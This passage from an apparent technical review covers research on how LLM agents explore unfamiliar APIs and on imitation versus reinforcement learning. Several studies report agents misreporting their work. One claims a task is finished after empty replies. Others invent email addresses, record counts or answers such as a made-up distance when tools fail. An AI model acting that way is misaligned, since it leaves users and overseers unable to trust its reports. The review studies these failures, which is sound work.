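Fine-tuning on a narrow set of tasks may make the problem worse. Engländer and colleagues trained three versions of Command A Reasoning on AppWorld's training tasks and three on a broad mixture of command-line tasks. On AppWorld, the versions trained on AppWorld used the offered solution in 3.7% of attempts and the broadly trained ones in 6.3%, and every broadly trained version did so more often than any version trained on AppWorld. On the original tasks, without the offered solution, the versions trained on AppWorld succeeded in 43.8% of single attempts and the broadly trained ones in 34.7%. Over ten attempts, the broadly trained versions solved slightly more of the tasks, 64.3% against 62.0%. The researchers take this as a sign that narrow training reduces the variety of approaches an agent tries, but the ten-attempt difference is about one task in a set of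 fewer than 60, so it is weak evidence.

The training data may have contributed. For each task, the researchers kept only the shortest successful attempt, which was the least likely to include a detour. They also tried three ways of building training data to encourage attention to surprises, including examples in which files disappeared and came back partway through a task. None made agents use the solutions more. A direct instruction worked better. On Terminal-Bench, telling gpt-oss-120b to examine every file it found raised its use of the solution from 23% to 37% and its success on the original tasks from 40.0% to 44.5%.

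### Calls made from memory

An agent that calls an API without reading its specification relies on what it learned in training. This works better for familiar services, and *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) measured the difference using 224 tasks on working copies of Slack, Google Calendar, Box (file storage) and Linear (project management). As in AppWorld, an agent passes only if it makes all the required changes and no others. Nine off-the-shelf models tried each task with no documentation (only the service's name and web address), with documentation for that service, and with documentation for all four services.

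In July 2025, Box created a natural experiment by releasing new APIs for Hubs, its feature for organising content into shared collections. Most of the models had finished training by then, so their training data could include Box's older APIs but not these. Documentation raised the average score by 19.0 points on tasks that used Hubs and by 3.4 points on other Box tasks. DeepSeek V3.2 gained about 32 points on Hubs tasks and lost one on the others. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception, with almost no gain on Hubs tasks.

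In one example, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to organise some research files in a Box hub. Without documentation, it relied on memory and tried Collections, an older Box feature with a similar purpose, got empty replies, and then reported that it had finished. With documentation, it created the hub in its first step and completed the task. A small agent could make the same mistake on an unseen app by using the nearest equivalent from an app it trained on. This mistake appears in a trajectory as a series of valid calls to the wrong feature, often with no errors.

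With documentation, the models chose the wrong API in only 0.5% of attempts, but no attempt with this error passed. Wrong arguments were far more common, but agents corrected many of them. Pysklo and colleagues used a language model to label attempts made with and without documentation, and 43% of all these attempts contained wrong arguments.

Small models seem to lose more than large ones when they have to find the right API themselves. Bechard and colleagues compared two kinds of agent on ServiceNow, GitLab (software development) and ERPNext (business administration). One kind chose from a ready-made set of tools, and the other worked out its own API calls from a command line, with no documentation. They tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and two smaller models, none of them fine-tuned for the work:

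| Model | Ready-made tools | Its own API calls |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 77.5% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 31.9% | 54.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.4% | 46.1% |

The smaller models did better with their own calls than with ready-made tools, but they also fell much further behind Gemini. In log-odds, Qwen trailed Gemini by 1.06 with its own calls and 0.23 with ready-made tools, while Gemma trailed by 1.39 and 0.66. Part of this difference arose because the ready-made tools couldn't perform 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks, which left little room for a strong model to pull ahead. Gemini may also remember more of these platforms' APIs, in which case the wider gap reflects memory as well as exploration.

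### When documentation doesn't help

Giving agents documentation, so that they don't have to call APIs from memory, has had mixed results. In Pysklo and colleagues' tests, documentation for the relevant service raised the share of tasks passed by 7.0 percentage points but had no clear effect on the main score, which gives more weight to tasks with many required changes. They suggest that documentation helps agents finish simple tasks and does less for complicated ones. On Linear, adding documentation for the three irrelevant services removed the benefit and left the average score four points lower than with no documentation.

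Bechard and colleagues let their command-line agents search each platform's official documentation, which came to about 61,000 pages for ServiceNow, 5,400 for ERPNext and 2,700 for GitLab.

| Platform | Sonnet 4.6 without | Sonnet 4.6 with | Opus 4.6 without | Opus 4.6 with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | 73.6% | 67.3% | 79.1% | 81.2% |
| GitLab | 76.5% | 79.1% | 80.2% | 78.7% |
| ERPNext | 67.6% | 72.3% | 76.8% | 76.3% |

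On ServiceNow, Sonnet did worse with documentation than without it and cost 41% more per task. The agents used a large share of their calls to find and read pages instead of doing the task. On ERPNext, Sonnet did better with documentation at almost the same cost. The researchers point out that ERPNext is the least common of the three platforms, so a model has more to learn from its documentation. This fits the Hubs result, but the evidence is weak. Opus showed neither effect, and if the two sets of attempts are treated as independent, Sonnet's drop on ServiceNow is a little under two standard errors and its gain on ERPNext is about one.

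In a trajectory with this kind of failure, the agent makes a long run of documentation calls and then has too few turns left to finish the task. This is less likely in AppWorld, where each specification covers a single API and the agent can request it by name. An agent moved from AppWorld to a real platform will probably have to treat finding the right page as a separate task.

### Empty results and plausible ones

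Some specifications leave out information the agent needs. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied commercial APIs that accept wrong values without returning an error. One API that searches for people reported 28,417 vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees when the caller wrote `vp` and gave the range as `51,200`. With `vice_president` instead of `vp`, it reported none. With the range written as `51-200`, it ignored the company size and reported 160,884, the same number as with no range. All these calls counted as successes, so the agent had no error to react to.

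A developer can check a suspicious call in a trajectory by repeating it without its filter. If the result stays the same, the service probably ignored the filter. If an empty result becomes a long list, the service may not have recognised the filter's value. The test isn't conclusive because a valid filter can also match everything or nothing. It helps to try a value that is known to work as well.

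Whether a wrong value produces an error depends largely on where the documentation lists the permitted values. Li and colleagues sent altered values to APIs from 27 companies. When the permitted values were in the machine-readable part of the specification, all 111 wrong values produced an error. When they appeared only in a written description, 44 of 61 wrong values failed silently. Of the 111 errors, 110 came from Monid, an intermediary service that checks each call against its specification before passing it on, so they are little evidence of how careful the companies themselves are. Li and colleagues disclose that they are affiliated with the organisation that runs Monid.

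The researchers then gave ordinary requests to twelve language models. For one argument, a person's department, the description gave "executive" as an example but left out the other permitted values. The models chose a wrong value in all 88 attempts. After the researchers listed the permitted values in the specification, the models made no mistakes in 89 attempts. Model size made almost no difference, so an agent that fails this way may be no worse at exploring than a much larger one. The fault is in the specification, and more training on other apps is unlikely to fix it.

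Few of the models detected that something had gone wrong. They tried another value in 11 of 94 longer trials that ended with an empty result, and none of those values worked. In 41% of the trials they told the user that no such records existed, and in 12% they made up a number.

A list of accepted values that looks complete but isn't can cause a subtler mistake. One API for car listings described the condition as "used or new", although it also accepted `cpo`, for certified pre-owned. When a request asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models chose `used` in all 23 attempts and got believable results for the wrong cars. Nothing in the reply shows the mistake, so a developer can find it only by comparing each argument with the original request.

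AppWorld is easier for agents because its specifications list the limits on each argument. So a good score on it is weak evidence that an agent will notice a silent failure elsewhere.

An API can also return a success code when a change hasn't taken effect. In one ServiceNow task, an administrator had to act temporarily as another user. The agent that Bechard and colleagues tested found what seemed to be the right API and got a success code, but the switch to the other user never happened. The agent would have noticed if it had checked which user it was acting as.

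### Errors that end the search

After an error, it is useful to check whether the agent's next step gave it any new information. Pysklo and colleagues classified what their nine models did after something went wrong. Of the attempts that included some form of recovery, the models looked up the correct value in about 80% and repeated the same failed call in 12%. Attempts with a lookup scored higher than those without one for eight of the nine models, and attempts with an identical retry scored lower than those without one, also for eight of the nine.

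The weakest model, Llama 4 Scout, repeated a failed call in 41% of these attempts, while the strongest, DeepSeek V3.2, did so in 3%. This doesn't prove that repetition caused the low scores because, as the researchers acknowledge, hard tasks may lead to both more repetition and more failures. But a developer can easily count repeated failed calls with a script and compare their rate on familiar and unseen apps.

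The wording of the error matters too. When Monid rejected a call in Li and colleagues' tests, the message named the faulty argument and listed its permitted values. When the companies' own servers rejected one, the message was only "Invalid input: HTTP 400". An agent can use the detailed message to correct the call, but after the generic one it has to go back to the specification or guess. If an agent gives up only when the errors are uninformative, better messages may help more than further training.

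The length of failed attempts also helps distinguish kinds of failure that a single failure rate would combine. On ServiceNow, failed attempts were more likely than successful ones to end after very few calls, and slightly more likely to run past 30. An agent that stops after three calls has given up too early, whereas one that reaches the turn limit after thirty may be stuck in a loop.

### Stopping with a wrong idea

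An agent can find the right API, call it correctly and still misunderstand what it does. *Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs* (Ashok, Thomason and May, 2026) tests this understanding separately with a benchmark called PAU (Python API Understanding). It contains 741 short Python functions whose code, names and documentation are hidden from the model. For each function, the model gets two examples of an input and its output, and can then try up to 25 inputs of its own. After each one, it revises its idea of what the function does and decides whether to stop. It then describes the function in words.

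A second language model compares each description with the true one and scores it from 1 to 5. As a further check, a third model writes code from the description, and the researchers run it on test inputs. Even when the third model was given the true descriptions, its code matched only 73% of the test outputs.

The strongest model, Claude-4-Opus, scored 2 or less on over 45% of the functions. More surprisingly, most models did no better with access to the function than with the two examples alone. According to the paper's text, only GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek and two Claude models improved significantly, though by small amounts (a figure caption lists only the Claude models). The small open models tested, including Qwen3-8B, did not improve significantly.

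Ashok and colleagues then had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, classify every failure of the three strongest models. In 48.7% of cases, the model hadn't explored enough. For example, one function removed every plus sign from a piece of text. Claude-4-Opus tried words such as "World" and "test", but never a plus sign or any other punctuation. Each word came back unchanged, so the model concluded that the function did nothing to text.

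Another 43.3% were reasoning errors, in which the model settled on an idea that its own results had already ruled out. One function checked whether a capital letter followed a lower-case letter. Claude-4-Opus tried "ABC" and got false, but still concluded that the function looked for any capital letter. Made-up examples accounted for 0.7% of failures, and badly formatted inputs for none.

These shares apply only to the three strongest models. The paper reports that smaller models were more overconfident and more often accepted ideas that contradicted the examples they had. The smallest ones also made up examples and wrote invalid inputs. But the paper doesn't count these errors for small models, so it's unclear whether insufficient exploration causes half of their failures as well.

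The agent's two main errors are misusing evidence and stopping too early, and its trajectory shows which one occurred. The agent misused evidence if an earlier reply contradicts its conclusion. If every reply fits both the conclusion and the truth, it stopped before making the call that would have shown which was right. More calls would help an agent that stopped too early, but might not help one that misused its evidence.

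PAU is harder than AppWorld in that it supplies no documentation. An agent using AppWorld's Amazon app can look up most of what a model in PAU has to discover. Exploring PAU is more like discovering the details that an incomplete specification leaves out, such as the department values in SilentProbe. But PAU's functions don't store anything, so trial calls are safer than in AppWorld, where one could put the wrong lamp in a cart.

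### Rewarding a small model for exploring

Ashok and colleagues added standard software-testing advice to the prompt, such as trying extreme values and changing one thing at a time, and scores fell. They suggest that the longer prompt confused the smaller models. Asking the models to keep a ranked list of possible explanations also lowered scores.

Training worked better. The researchers used reinforcement learning in which a critic, a second copy of the same small model, scored each step separately. Unlike the agent, the critic can see the true description of the function, which makes guesses easier to judge, so it doesn't need to be more capable than the agent. The critic's weights stay fixed during training, and it isn't needed afterwards.

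The critic rates how much each proposed input would reveal. Inputs that cause an error lose points. After each result, the critic also rates the agent's current description, and the agent receives the reward

$$r = 2(s + b)$$

where $s$ is the rating on a scale from 0 to 1, and $b$ depends on whether the agent stops:

- $b = 1$ if it stops with a good description ($s > 0.7$)
- $b = -1$ if it stops with a worse one
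- $b = 1$ if it continues with a poor one ($s < 0.3$)
- $b = 0$ in all other cases

An agent therefore gets −1 if it stops with a description rated 0.5, and 2.4 if it continues with one rated 0.2. The only other parts of the scheme are small penalties for long answers and one for running out of steps.

The team trained on about 3,900 other functions and compared this method with four alternatives. The table gives average description scores out of 5 for two small models.

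| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.92 | 1.99 |
| Imitating attempts by GPT-4o-mini | 1.96 | 2.02 |
| Imitating attempts by a teacher that knew the answer | 1.81 | 1.79 |
| Reward for the final description only | 1.86 | 1.91 |
| Reward at every step, from a critic that couldn't see the answer | 1.22 | 1.34 |
| Reward at every step, from a critic that could see the answer | 2.04 | 2.13 |

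The teacher that knew the answer did harm because it had nothing to discover. It usually made at most three well-chosen calls and then stated the answer, so the models that imitated it learned to stop early and averaged fewer than one call per function. With the informed critic, the same two models averaged 12.5 and 15.3 calls. When they had only the two fixed examples, they did no better than before, so the gain came from exploring and interpreting results rather than from better initial guesses.

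After this training, Qwen3-8B scored 2.591, nearly matching GPT-5-mini's 2.595. That is impressive for a model of its size, but both scores are low on a scale from 1 to 5, and the trained models improved by only 0.13 on average. Some of the extra calls may also be a side effect of the reward, which the agent receives again each time it continues with a poor description.

The result shows that a small model can learn to explore more, at least on new functions of the kind it was trained on. The study did not test whether this carries over to applications. An agent that made 15 calls to each unfamiliar API would soon run out of turns in AppWorld, where a Test-Challenge task involves about ten APIs and most researchers allow 40 or 50 turns. The agent would also have to learn which calls are safe to try.

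## Choosing between imitation and reward

Whether an agent is trained by supervised fine-tuning (imitation) or reinforcement learning (reward) may affect how it explores. The person or model writing a demonstration may already know which API to call, so the demonstration leaves out the search for it. A model that copies the demonstration learns which Spotify APIs to call, which is little help on Amazon. Similarly, in Ashok and colleagues' experiment with hidden functions, models that imitated an informed teacher almost stopped exploring.

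A model trained with a reward has to find the right API itself during training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent reads specifications in half of its attempts, and passes 60% of those but only 30% of the others. Its average is 45%, so the attempts where it reads specifications tend to score above average and the others below. Training then makes the agent more likely to read specifications, even though the reward doesn't score that directly.

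This is only a hypothesis, and it may be wrong for two reasons. First, a demonstration can include lookups if its author also had to look things up. Second, reward training reinforces lookups only while they help on the training apps. Once a model knows Spotify well enough to skip its specifications, training no longer encourages it to read them.

### How LOOP scores an attempt

Chen and colleagues ran the first controlled comparison of the two approaches on AppWorld, starting every method from Qwen2.5-32B. Their own method, LOOP (leave-one-out proximal policy optimisation), is a form of reinforcement learning. In each round, the model made six attempts at each of 40 tasks, drawn at random from the 72 tasks in the 24 training scenarios. The best training run took 42 hours on 16 H100 GPUs.

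The reward was the share of a task's tests that the attempt passed. An attempt that passed four tests out of five received 0.8, even though AppWorld counts it as a failure. LOOP compares each reward with the average of the other attempts at the same task:

$$A_k = R_k - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i \neq k} R_i$$

Here $R_k$ is the reward for attempt $k$, $K$ is the number of attempts, and $A_k$ is the advantage. Training makes the text of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

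GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the most common alternative, subtracts the average of all the attempts and then divides by their standard deviation:

$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Suppose six attempts at a task receive rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.25.

| Reward | Average of the other five | LOOP advantage | GRPO advantage |
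|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 2.0 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | −0.30 | −1.0 |

Leaving the attempt's own reward out of the average makes little difference, because it only multiplies every advantage by 6/5. Dividing by the standard deviation matters more. On an easier task, five attempts might receive 1 and the sixth 0.9 for failing one test in ten. LOOP gives the sixth attempt an advantage of −0.1, but GRPO gives it about −2.2, which is larger in magnitude than any advantage in the table.

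GRPO divides each attempt's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards for that task, so it puts a lot of weight on tasks where the attempts score almost the same. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model learns more from tasks it solves only sometimes. When they added this division to LOOP, its score fell by 9.4 points on Test-Normal and 5.9 on Test-Challenge.

If all six attempts receive the same reward, every advantage is zero under either formula and the model learns nothing from the task. Turn-level supervision, which scores each step separately, can still provide a training signal in some of these cases.

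LOOP also differs from the team's implementation of GRPO by updating the model several times from the same batch of attempts. To keep these updates stable, it stops adjusting a token once its probability has moved too far from its value when the model made the attempt. Applying this limit to whole turns instead gave 64.1 on Test-Normal and 40.8 on Test-Challenge, while applying it to whole attempts gave only 53.3 and 27.7. A developer who implements reinforcement learning from a short description could easily lose more points by getting a detail like this wrong than by choosing the wrong method.

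### Results on familiar and unseen apps

| Training | What the model learned from | Test-Normal | Test-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 39.2 | 21.0 |
| Reference solutions | AppWorld's solution programs | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Rejection sampling | Its own successes, collected before training | 47.9 | 26.4 |
| Expert iteration | Its own successes, collected again each round | 58.3 | 32.8 |
| GRPO | All its own attempts, with rewards | 59.0 | 42.7 |
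| LOOP | All its own attempts, with rewards | 71.3 | 45.7 |

The GRPO row is for a version trained without the KL penalty, the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. LOOP also leaves it out. With the penalty, GRPO scored 58.0 and 39.5.

Expert iteration and GRPO are nearly tied on Test-Normal, but GRPO is ten points ahead on Test-Challenge. Chen and colleagues used mostly the same settings for expert iteration as for reinforcement learning. The main difference is that expert iteration discards every attempt that fails a test and trains the model to imitate the rest.

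The model imitated its own trajectories, which included whatever lookups it had made, so a lack of lookups in the training data can't explain the gap. A more likely explanation is that expert iteration gives a lucky guess the same weight as a careful lookup if both attempts pass. Expert iteration also only removes failed guesses from the training data, whereas GRPO directly makes them less likely. The team also observed that expert iteration overfitted more to the training tasks.

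The ten-point gap may overstate GRPO's lead, because the table shows its best run. GRPO averaged 39.3 on Test-Challenge over three training runs, which reduces its lead to 6.5 points, but the team didn't repeat expert iteration in the same way. RLOO, a simpler form of reinforcement learning that uses the same leave-one-out advantage, averaged 56.3 on Test-Normal and 31.9 on Test-Challenge. That is no better than expert iteration, so learning from rewards doesn't guarantee better results on unseen apps.

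The case for reward looks even weaker when we compare gains over the untrained model. In log-odds, rejection sampling gained 84% as much on Test-Challenge as on Test-Normal, expert iteration 79% and LOOP 85%. LOOP improved the model far more, but about the same proportion of the improvement carried over to Test-Challenge. GRPO was the only exception, gaining more on Test-Challenge than on Test-Normal. So LOOP's high score on unseen apps is mostly a sign that the model learned more, and only weak evidence that rewards produce skills that transfer better.

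### Why the reference solutions did so badly

Fine-tuning on reference solutions made the model perform far worse than it did with no training. The people who wrote AppWorld's solution programs knew what was in the databases. For example, one task requires the agent to read a text message and work out which films to recommend. The solution program can't interpret the message, so the answer has to be written into it.

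Chen and colleagues divided each program into steps and used its comments as the agent's reasoning. After every step they inserted the reply "Execution successful." The training examples therefore contained no API results and gave the model no practice in reading them.

Scores fell on every split at first, even on the training tasks. They later recovered to near-perfect on the training tasks, but not on the others. According to the appendix, the model gradually stopped using the environment to solve tasks and started repeating memorised steps. Partway through, it could do neither well, because its memory of the steps was imperfect and it had lost much of its ability to recover from mistakes.

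This result fits the hypothesis that training on copied solutions can teach a model the answer without teaching it how to search for it. But it is an extreme case, because the model had only one example per task and those examples lacked the outputs that a real trajectory contains. A developer should avoid training on solution programs in this form, but the result is weak evidence about demonstrations from an agent that had to explore.

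### What changed in the agent's behaviour

To see what the model had learned from LOOP, Chen and colleagues compared its attempts at the development and training tasks before and after training, with three attempts per task.

| Measure | Development: before | Development: after | Training: before | Training: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification lookups per attempt | 3.0 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
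| Execution errors per turn | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Failed APIs never called successfully later | 23% | 8% | 29% | 4% |
| "Assume", "assumed" or "assuming" per attempt | 0.68 | 0.02 | 1.94 | 1.54 |
| "Dummy" per attempt | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The word "dummy" usually meant that the agent was using a made-up value, such as a false password, instead of looking up the real one. In one training task, the agent had to like Venmo payments that involved the user's roommates. Early in training, it tried to search the phone's contacts without an access token and got an error. It then invented four email addresses for the roommates and used them to choose which payments to like. Late in training, it read the phone app's documentation, logged in and found the real roommates.

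Lookups doubled on the training tasks, which the model had attempted repeatedly. This is evidence against the worry that the agent would memorise the training apps and stop reading the documentation. A ModelScope tutorial on training agents with AppWorld describes a similar change but gives no scores. Before reinforcement learning, the agent called APIs that didn't exist and tried to use protected ones without a token. Afterwards, it consulted the documentation first.

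Some of the other measures are less reliable. Words about assuming almost disappeared on the development tasks but fell by only a fifth on the training tasks. The measure of failed APIs is meant to show how often the agent gives up after an error, but it also counts sensible switches to a better API. Part of the drop may therefore be due to the agent choosing the right API more often from the start.

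The trained agent also kept several ways of solving the same task. In 100 attempts at the roommate task, it succeeded 98 times, using 94 different sequences of API calls. Some attempts began with the phone's contacts and others with the Venmo feed. Chen and colleagues suggest that this variety encourages exploration early in training and limits overfitting later, which might explain how 72 tasks could be enough.

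These measurements don't show that lookups caused the better scores on Test-Challenge. The development and training tasks use only familiar apps, and the team didn't publish the same counts for expert iteration or GRPO. A developer could test this by counting how often each trained model reads Amazon's and Gmail's specifications. The developer could also have the software insert each specification just before the agent calls the API. If the model trained with expert iteration then caught up with GRPO on unseen apps, missing lookups would probably explain the gap.

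### Newer results with Qwen3.5

A more recent comparison, *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), trained three sizes of Qwen3.5 on AppWorld's 90 training tasks, using supervised fine-tuning and several forms of reinforcement learning, including GRPO. Each cell gives the Test-Normal score, then the Test-Challenge score.

| Model size | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
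| 4 billion | 17.8 / 10.7 | 19.9 / 10.0 | 66.3 / 46.5 |
| 9 billion | 19.5 / 12.6 | 31.7 / 20.1 | 72.8 / 60.8 |
| 35 billion | 37.3 / 27.8 | 49.8 / 31.6 | 75.0 / 66.7 |

GRPO's scores are averages over three training runs, not results from the best run. Its gains on unseen apps are large. For the biggest model, GRPO added 38 points on Test-Normal and 39 on Test-Challenge, while supervised fine-tuning added 12.5 and only 3.8.

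This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can improve performance on unseen apps, but weaker evidence against imitation. Ma and colleagues say only that the imitated trajectories were generated on AppWorld. If a weak model generated them, or there were few of them, supervised fine-tuning would have done badly for reasons unrelated to exploration. Fine-tuning barely improved the 4-billion-parameter model even on familiar apps, so there was hardly any improvement to carry over to unseen ones.

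The team also tested the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models on parts of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of general tool use. GRPO changed their scores by little more than one point in either direction. Training on AppWorld had raised their Test-Normal scores by around 50 points without harming or improving their general tool use. Much of what the models learned may be specific to AppWorld, such as how to use its documentation calls, access tokens and Python environment. Amazon and Gmail share all of these with the training apps, but a company's own platform might not.

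### Demonstrations from an agent that had to search

The best evidence for imitation comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-32B on trajectories from Claude 3.5 Sonnet V2. Claude had to solve each task by working in AppWorld, so its trajectories presumably include the lookups that the solution programs leave out.

Their agent saves the functions it writes in a library and can reuse them in later tasks. For comparison, they trained an ordinary agent with a version of GRPO that is close to LOOP and omits the KL penalty and the division by the standard deviation.

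| Agent | Test-Normal | Test-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, untrained | 39.2 | 21.0 |
| Ordinary agent, reinforcement learning | 69.2 | 40.7 |
| Library agent, untrained | 30.7 | 15.3 |
| Library agent, imitating Claude | 55.2 | 37.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet V2, ordinary agent | 57.1 | 49.2 |

Imitation was 14 points behind reinforcement learning on familiar apps but only 3.5 points behind on unseen ones. This contradicts the simple version of the hypothesis, that imitation should fall further behind on unseen apps.

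Part of the gain from imitation may come from learning the library format, which the untrained model struggled with. But the imitating agent still scored 16 points higher than the untrained ordinary agent on both splits. The saved functions don't explain the result either, since the agent scored almost the same on Test-Normal (54.8) with an empty library.

The student came within two points of Claude, its teacher, on Test-Normal but was 12 points behind on Test-Challenge. It may have copied Claude's calls on familiar apps without fully learning how Claude decides what to look up.

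The agent trained by imitation also used fewer tokens. On Test-Challenge it generated about 1,900 per task, compared with about 5,200 for the agent trained with reinforcement learning. A developer who pays per token might accept a slightly lower score for the lower cost.

Developers can also train a model by imitation first and then by reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues did this with the imitating agent, which reached 72.0 on Test-Normal and 50.1 on Test-Challenge. With the same reinforcement learning alone, the untrained model reached only 40.7 on Test-Normal, because it used the library so badly that it had few good attempts to learn from. Training it first on its own trajectories raised the final score to 66.5, so most of the benefit of the first stage didn't depend on Claude.

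On unseen apps, the combined method beat reinforcement learning on the ordinary agent by more than nine points. Imitation can't be credited with the whole gain, because the method also added a library and an extra reward for reusing functions.

The source of the demonstrations and the range of apps they cover both matter. Lee and colleagues' best model scored 65.4 on Test-Challenge after supervised fine-tuning on a wide range of invented apps.

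### When tools, replies and requests change

Even on a familiar application, an agent may meet a renamed API or a new error message. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether either kind of training prepares an agent for this. They call the problem OpenAgent and studied it with the small model Qwen2.5-7B, in a sandbox with 12 tools for looking up addresses, phone numbers, distances and ticket prices for places in Beijing. A question can require up to six steps.

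The team trained one copy of the model on clean demonstrations, in which every call worked as expected, and another with GRPO, mostly rewarding correct answers. On 880 test questions with the original tools, the copy trained by imitation was right 82% of the time and the one trained by reward 91%. The team then changed the sandbox in various ways, and the table shows how much of its original accuracy each model kept. Where the team changed one tool at a time, the figure is an average over the three tools tested.

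| Change | Imitation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant text surrounds the request | 91% | 67% |
| The request is vague or oddly worded | 95% | 82% |
| A tool has a random name | 79% | 94% |
| A familiar tool name has a new function | 61% | 75% |
| A tool returns an empty result | 67% | 68% |
| An error message names a replacement tool | 70% | 98% |
| Tools must run in the reverse order | 48% | 48% |
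| The tools and questions are about medical services | 72% | 96% |

The move to medical services is the closest to an unseen app, and there the reward-trained model did much better. But each medical tool had an exact counterpart among the original tools, so the agent could follow the same plan. Reversing the order in which tools depended on one another cut both models' accuracy by more than half. Training with reward seems to have helped the model recognise a familiar plan under new names, but not work out a new one.

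The reward-trained model was also more easily distracted by irrelevant text in the request. With such text present, it answered 61% of the questions correctly, compared with 75% for the model trained by imitation. The large difference in how the two models handle tools therefore doesn't mean the reward-trained model is more robust in general.

The clearest sign that imitation can damage exploration comes from the tests in which an error message named a replacement tool. Lv and colleagues gave each agent a score for how quickly it stopped making the failed call:

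$$e^{-(n-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of invalid attempts. An agent that switches after one failure scores 1, and one that needs two scores about 0.37. The untrained model averaged 0.90 over the three tools. After training by imitation it averaged only 0.21, whereas the reward-trained model averaged 0.99. The untrained model could already respond to such errors, and copying clean demonstrations largely removed that ability.

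In a similar test, a tool reported that it now required `mode=3`. The reward-trained agent repeated the call with the new value, while the imitation-trained agent made up an explanation of what the new mode meant and moved on to a different tool.

Neither agent was good at recognising unsolvable questions. When a necessary tool failed and nothing could replace it, the model trained by imitation answered as if the call had worked. The reward-trained model often detected the failure but made up an answer anyway, in one case a distance of 10,000 metres. Every training question had a solution, so this model had never received a reward for admitting failure. AppWorld's training tasks are all solvable too, so an agent that learns from them to keep trying after an error might also keep trying when it should tell the user that the task is impossible.

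The sandbox is easier to explore than AppWorld because the prompt contains the specifications of all 12 tools, so the study tests whether an agent pays attention to the documentation and tool replies it already has, but not whether it looks for them. The researchers replaced the distance tool with a real mapping service, retrained both models and found similar patterns, so the results don't depend entirely on simulated tool replies.

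### Adding surprises to the demonstrations

If clean demonstrations cause these problems, a developer can make them less clean. Lv and colleagues call their method perturbation-augmented fine-tuning. It keeps 70% of the original trajectories and replaces the rest with altered versions of three kinds:

- **Unexpected replies.** The tool returns an error or a new instruction partway through, and the trajectory shows the agent correcting its call.
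- **Unsolvable tasks.** A necessary tool fails for good, and the trajectory ends with the agent saying that it can't answer.
- **New names.** The tools have different names and reworded descriptions, so the agent has to read what they do.

The model still learns by imitation, but some of the examples it imitates show recovery from a problem. The team tested the method on one difficult change for each type of failure. The first three rows show the change in accuracy relative to the unaltered sandbox, and the last row shows the share of unsolvable questions that the agent correctly refused.

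| Test | Clean demonstrations | With altered trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| A familiar name has a new function | −50.4% | −4.1% |
| An error names a replacement tool | −45.3% | −5.3% |
| Tools must run in the reverse order | −28.0% | −9.8% |
| Refusals of unsolvable questions | 0.2% | 99.6% |

The improvements are large, but their exact size is uncertain. The paper's detailed results show a 52% loss for the reversed order after clean training, not 28%, and a loss of at most 41% for any tool in the replacement test.

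The tests also resemble the training examples. The researchers generated the new names without using the test names, but the altered trajectories include errors that redirect the agent to another tool, as one of the tests does. The near-perfect refusal rate was measured on the kind of fatal error the model had practised on. Surprises of a kind absent from the training data would be a harder test.

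When the model was trained on one kind of alteration at a time, some of what it learned was narrow. Training only on unexpected replies reduced the loss in the replacement test to 3.2%, but the model still refused only 1.7% of unsolvable questions. Training only on unsolvable tasks raised refusals to 99.2% but left a loss of 36.5% in the replacement test. Training only on new names had a broader effect, reducing the loss from misleading names to 14.9% and the loss from the reversed order to 10.6%, although none of those examples was designed to teach a new order. A model that has to read descriptions because the names keep changing may also follow them when they give a different sequence of steps.

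## Training an agent to try unfamiliar APIs without wasting turns

An agent needs trial calls on an unseen app, but they use up turns. If it makes too few, it may never discover that a product has to be in the cart before it can be gift-wrapped, and if it makes too many, it may discover this but run out of turns before it places the order.

Fang and colleagues describe an agent they trained with GRPO that ran out of turns while trying to buy earphones with the cheaper kind of gift wrapping. By its 25th call, the agent had learned that Amazon's own wrapping cost $5 and a separate wrapper $10, and had found the payment card and delivery address. It then spent ten more calls on pages such as its browsing history, old orders, recommendations and reviews, and never placed the order.

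GRPO gives every turn in an attempt the same advantage, so when an attempt passes, training reinforces its wasted calls along with its useful ones. Wasted calls lower the reward if they make the agent run out of turns, and over many attempts this should discourage them. But they don't lower the reward on tasks that leave turns to spare.

### Rewarding calls that match a known solution

A developer can instead score each step separately. Qu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MatchTIR*, compare the agent's calls with those in a reference solution. If a call uses the wrong API, its similarity to a reference call is zero. If it uses the right one, the similarity is

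$$S = \frac{1 + J + v}{2 + n}$$

where $n$ is the number of arguments in the reference call, $v$ is the number that the agent filled in correctly, and $J$ is the overlap between the two sets of argument names (the number they share, divided by the number that appear in either). Suppose the reference call adds a lamp to the wish list and has two arguments, an access token and a product ID. A call with the right token but the wrong product scores (1 + 1 + 1)/4, or 0.75.

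The method then pairs the agent's calls with the reference calls to maximise total similarity, using each call at most once. Each paired call by the agent earns a reward equal to its similarity to the matching reference call. An unpaired call earns zero, or a penalty if the developer sets one.

As a result, a failed call that leads to the right one gets no credit. In one of Qu and colleagues' examples, an agent had to find a castle overlooking a valley. It searched for a castle near "valley" and found nothing, then used another tool to learn that the valley was Yosemite and searched again with that name. The second search scored 1 and the first scored 0, although the agent looked up the name because the first search had failed.

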